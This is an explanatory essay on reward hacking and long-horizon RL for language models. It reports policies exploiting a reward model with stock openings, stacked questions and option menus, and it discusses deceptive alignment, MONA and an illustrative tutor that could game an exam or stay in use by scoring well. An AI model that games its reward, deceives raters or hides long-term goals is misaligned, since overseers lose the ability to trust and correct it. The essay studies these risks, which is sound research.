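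In single-turn training, the reward model's score rose throughout the 200 steps, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%. Replies also tended to ask several questions at once or end with a choice between two options.

The team thought longer episodes might help. If the policy had to continue its own conversations, the reward model's input would include the earlier replies, and it might penalize the repetition. In the multi-turn version, a language model played the patient and the policy wrote up to four replies. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and every token in the episode received the same advantage, based on the average score.

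The reward model's score again kept rising, while the MindEval score improved at first and then declined. Some of the same exploits appeared, including stacked questions and menus of options.

Retraining the reward model did not solve the problem either. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 comparisons that targeted the known exploits. The policy's MindEval score again rose and then fell, and most of the exploits were new.

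The paper's own method, Dynalize, did better. Every five steps, a separate language model checks recent replies for bad patterns that the reward model seems to score highly, and writes a penalty for any new one. In single-turn training, the MindEval score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. In multi-turn training, it stayed high. The model that wrote the penalties also judged MindEval, but two other judges confirmed the single-turn result.

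This experiment addresses only part of the dispute. It did not test the rewards that Silver and Sutton propose, because it lengthened the episode but still scored replies one at a time and did not measure whether the patient benefited. Stacking questions also raises the score of a single reply, so MONA would not remove the incentive to do it. The longer episodes did not correct a faulty reward model, but there is no sign that they made reward hacking worse.

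### Short episodes and long-term goals

Another dispute is about the goals a model learns. Some AI safety researchers argue that pretraining makes a model short-sighted, or "myopic", because it learns to predict only the next token. RLHF gives each token credit for the score of the whole response, so it can reinforce tokens that set up a better ending. On this view, RLHF removes a safeguard against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue its own goals later.

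Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on robots and Atari games, thinks this difference matters little for deception. He describes RLHF as roughly predicting the next token of a high-scoring response, with negative weight on worse-than-average ones. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text by people who often had long-term aims, so either kind of training can produce a model that chooses actions for their consequences.

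Christiano adds that the dangerous model is one with a much longer-term goal that behaves well in the current episode as a means to that goal, not one concerned only with its score in the episode. Such a model could predict tokens accurately for the same reason it could write responses people like. Good performance would look the same in both kinds of training, so episode length would not reveal the goal. He expects RLHF to lead eventually to systems that try to fool their raters, but treats that as a different problem.

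His argument compares one token with one response. It partly extends to longer tasks, because a model with a hidden goal could also behave well for 50 turns. But long tasks may give a model more practice at planning, and the argument does not show that this practice is harmless.

Short updates do not guarantee short-sighted thinking either. Take any approval function M(s, a) and define a reward for moving from situation s to s′:

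R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the next action a′. With discount γ, the optimal Q-value for this reward is exactly M(s, a). The same actions are therefore best whether a policy maximizes M one step at a time or R over the whole task. If the overseer approves actions for their long-term effects, a policy can gain by working out those effects for itself.

The case for MONA still holds after this result, because it depends on the source of the approval, not on how the policy reasons. An overseer who judges a strange action by its apparent usefulness may give it a low score, even if the action would have led to a high reward. But Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model may still pursue a hack that its training never encouraged. The follow-up post adds that MONA does not directly address goals that a model learns by generalizing wrongly from training.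 It might help indirectly, by not teaching models to hide their reasoning from monitors.

### A tutor under three rewards

Suppose a Spanish tutor could use four strategies. It could give answers immediately, make students try first, make the exercises easier each week so that students feel fluent, or spend the first month on listening alone. In this example, the listening strategy works better than any expert expects. The scores below are invented.

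| Strategy | Approval of the next reply | Approval at the end of the course | Overseer's forecast of learning | Actual learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give answers at once | **0.8** | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Make students try first | 0.6 | 0.7 | **0.8** | 0.8 |
| Make exercises easier each week | 0.7 | **0.9** | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| A month of listening | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | **0.9** |

Training the tutor on students' approval of its next reply rewards giving answers, as Silver and Sutton would predict. Training on their approval at the end of the course accounts for the whole experience, but it rewards setting easier exercises, because students mistake comfort for progress. The safety case against long horizons is about strategies like this one. Training on the overseer's forecast avoids both problems and produces a tutor that teaches well, but the tutor does not learn to use the month of listening.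 The MONA paper acknowledges this kind of drawback.

Silver and Sutton would reward the tutor for exam results instead of the students' approval. If the exam measured learning accurately and the tutor could not influence it, the month of listening would earn more reward. If the tutor also helped to write the exam, it could earn more by making the questions easy, much as the programming model did with its tests. Either way, the tutor would have to try the month of listening to learn that it works, and with passive exploration it might never do so.

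The forecast can also go wrong. Filan raised an objection with Lindner that came from the researcher Richard Ngo. In Ngo's example, an AI writes a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer approves the opening after imagining the finished book, and may like that book because of propaganda in it. The tutor's overseer could similarly approve the easier exercises after picturing a confident student at the end of the course. Running the course with simulated students might correct that mistake, but it would make approval depend on outcomes again, as the frozen model did in the loan experiment.

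Christiano's concern applies to every column. A tutor whose main goal was to stay in use could adopt whichever strategy scored best, and it would then score the same as a tutor whose goal was for students to learn.
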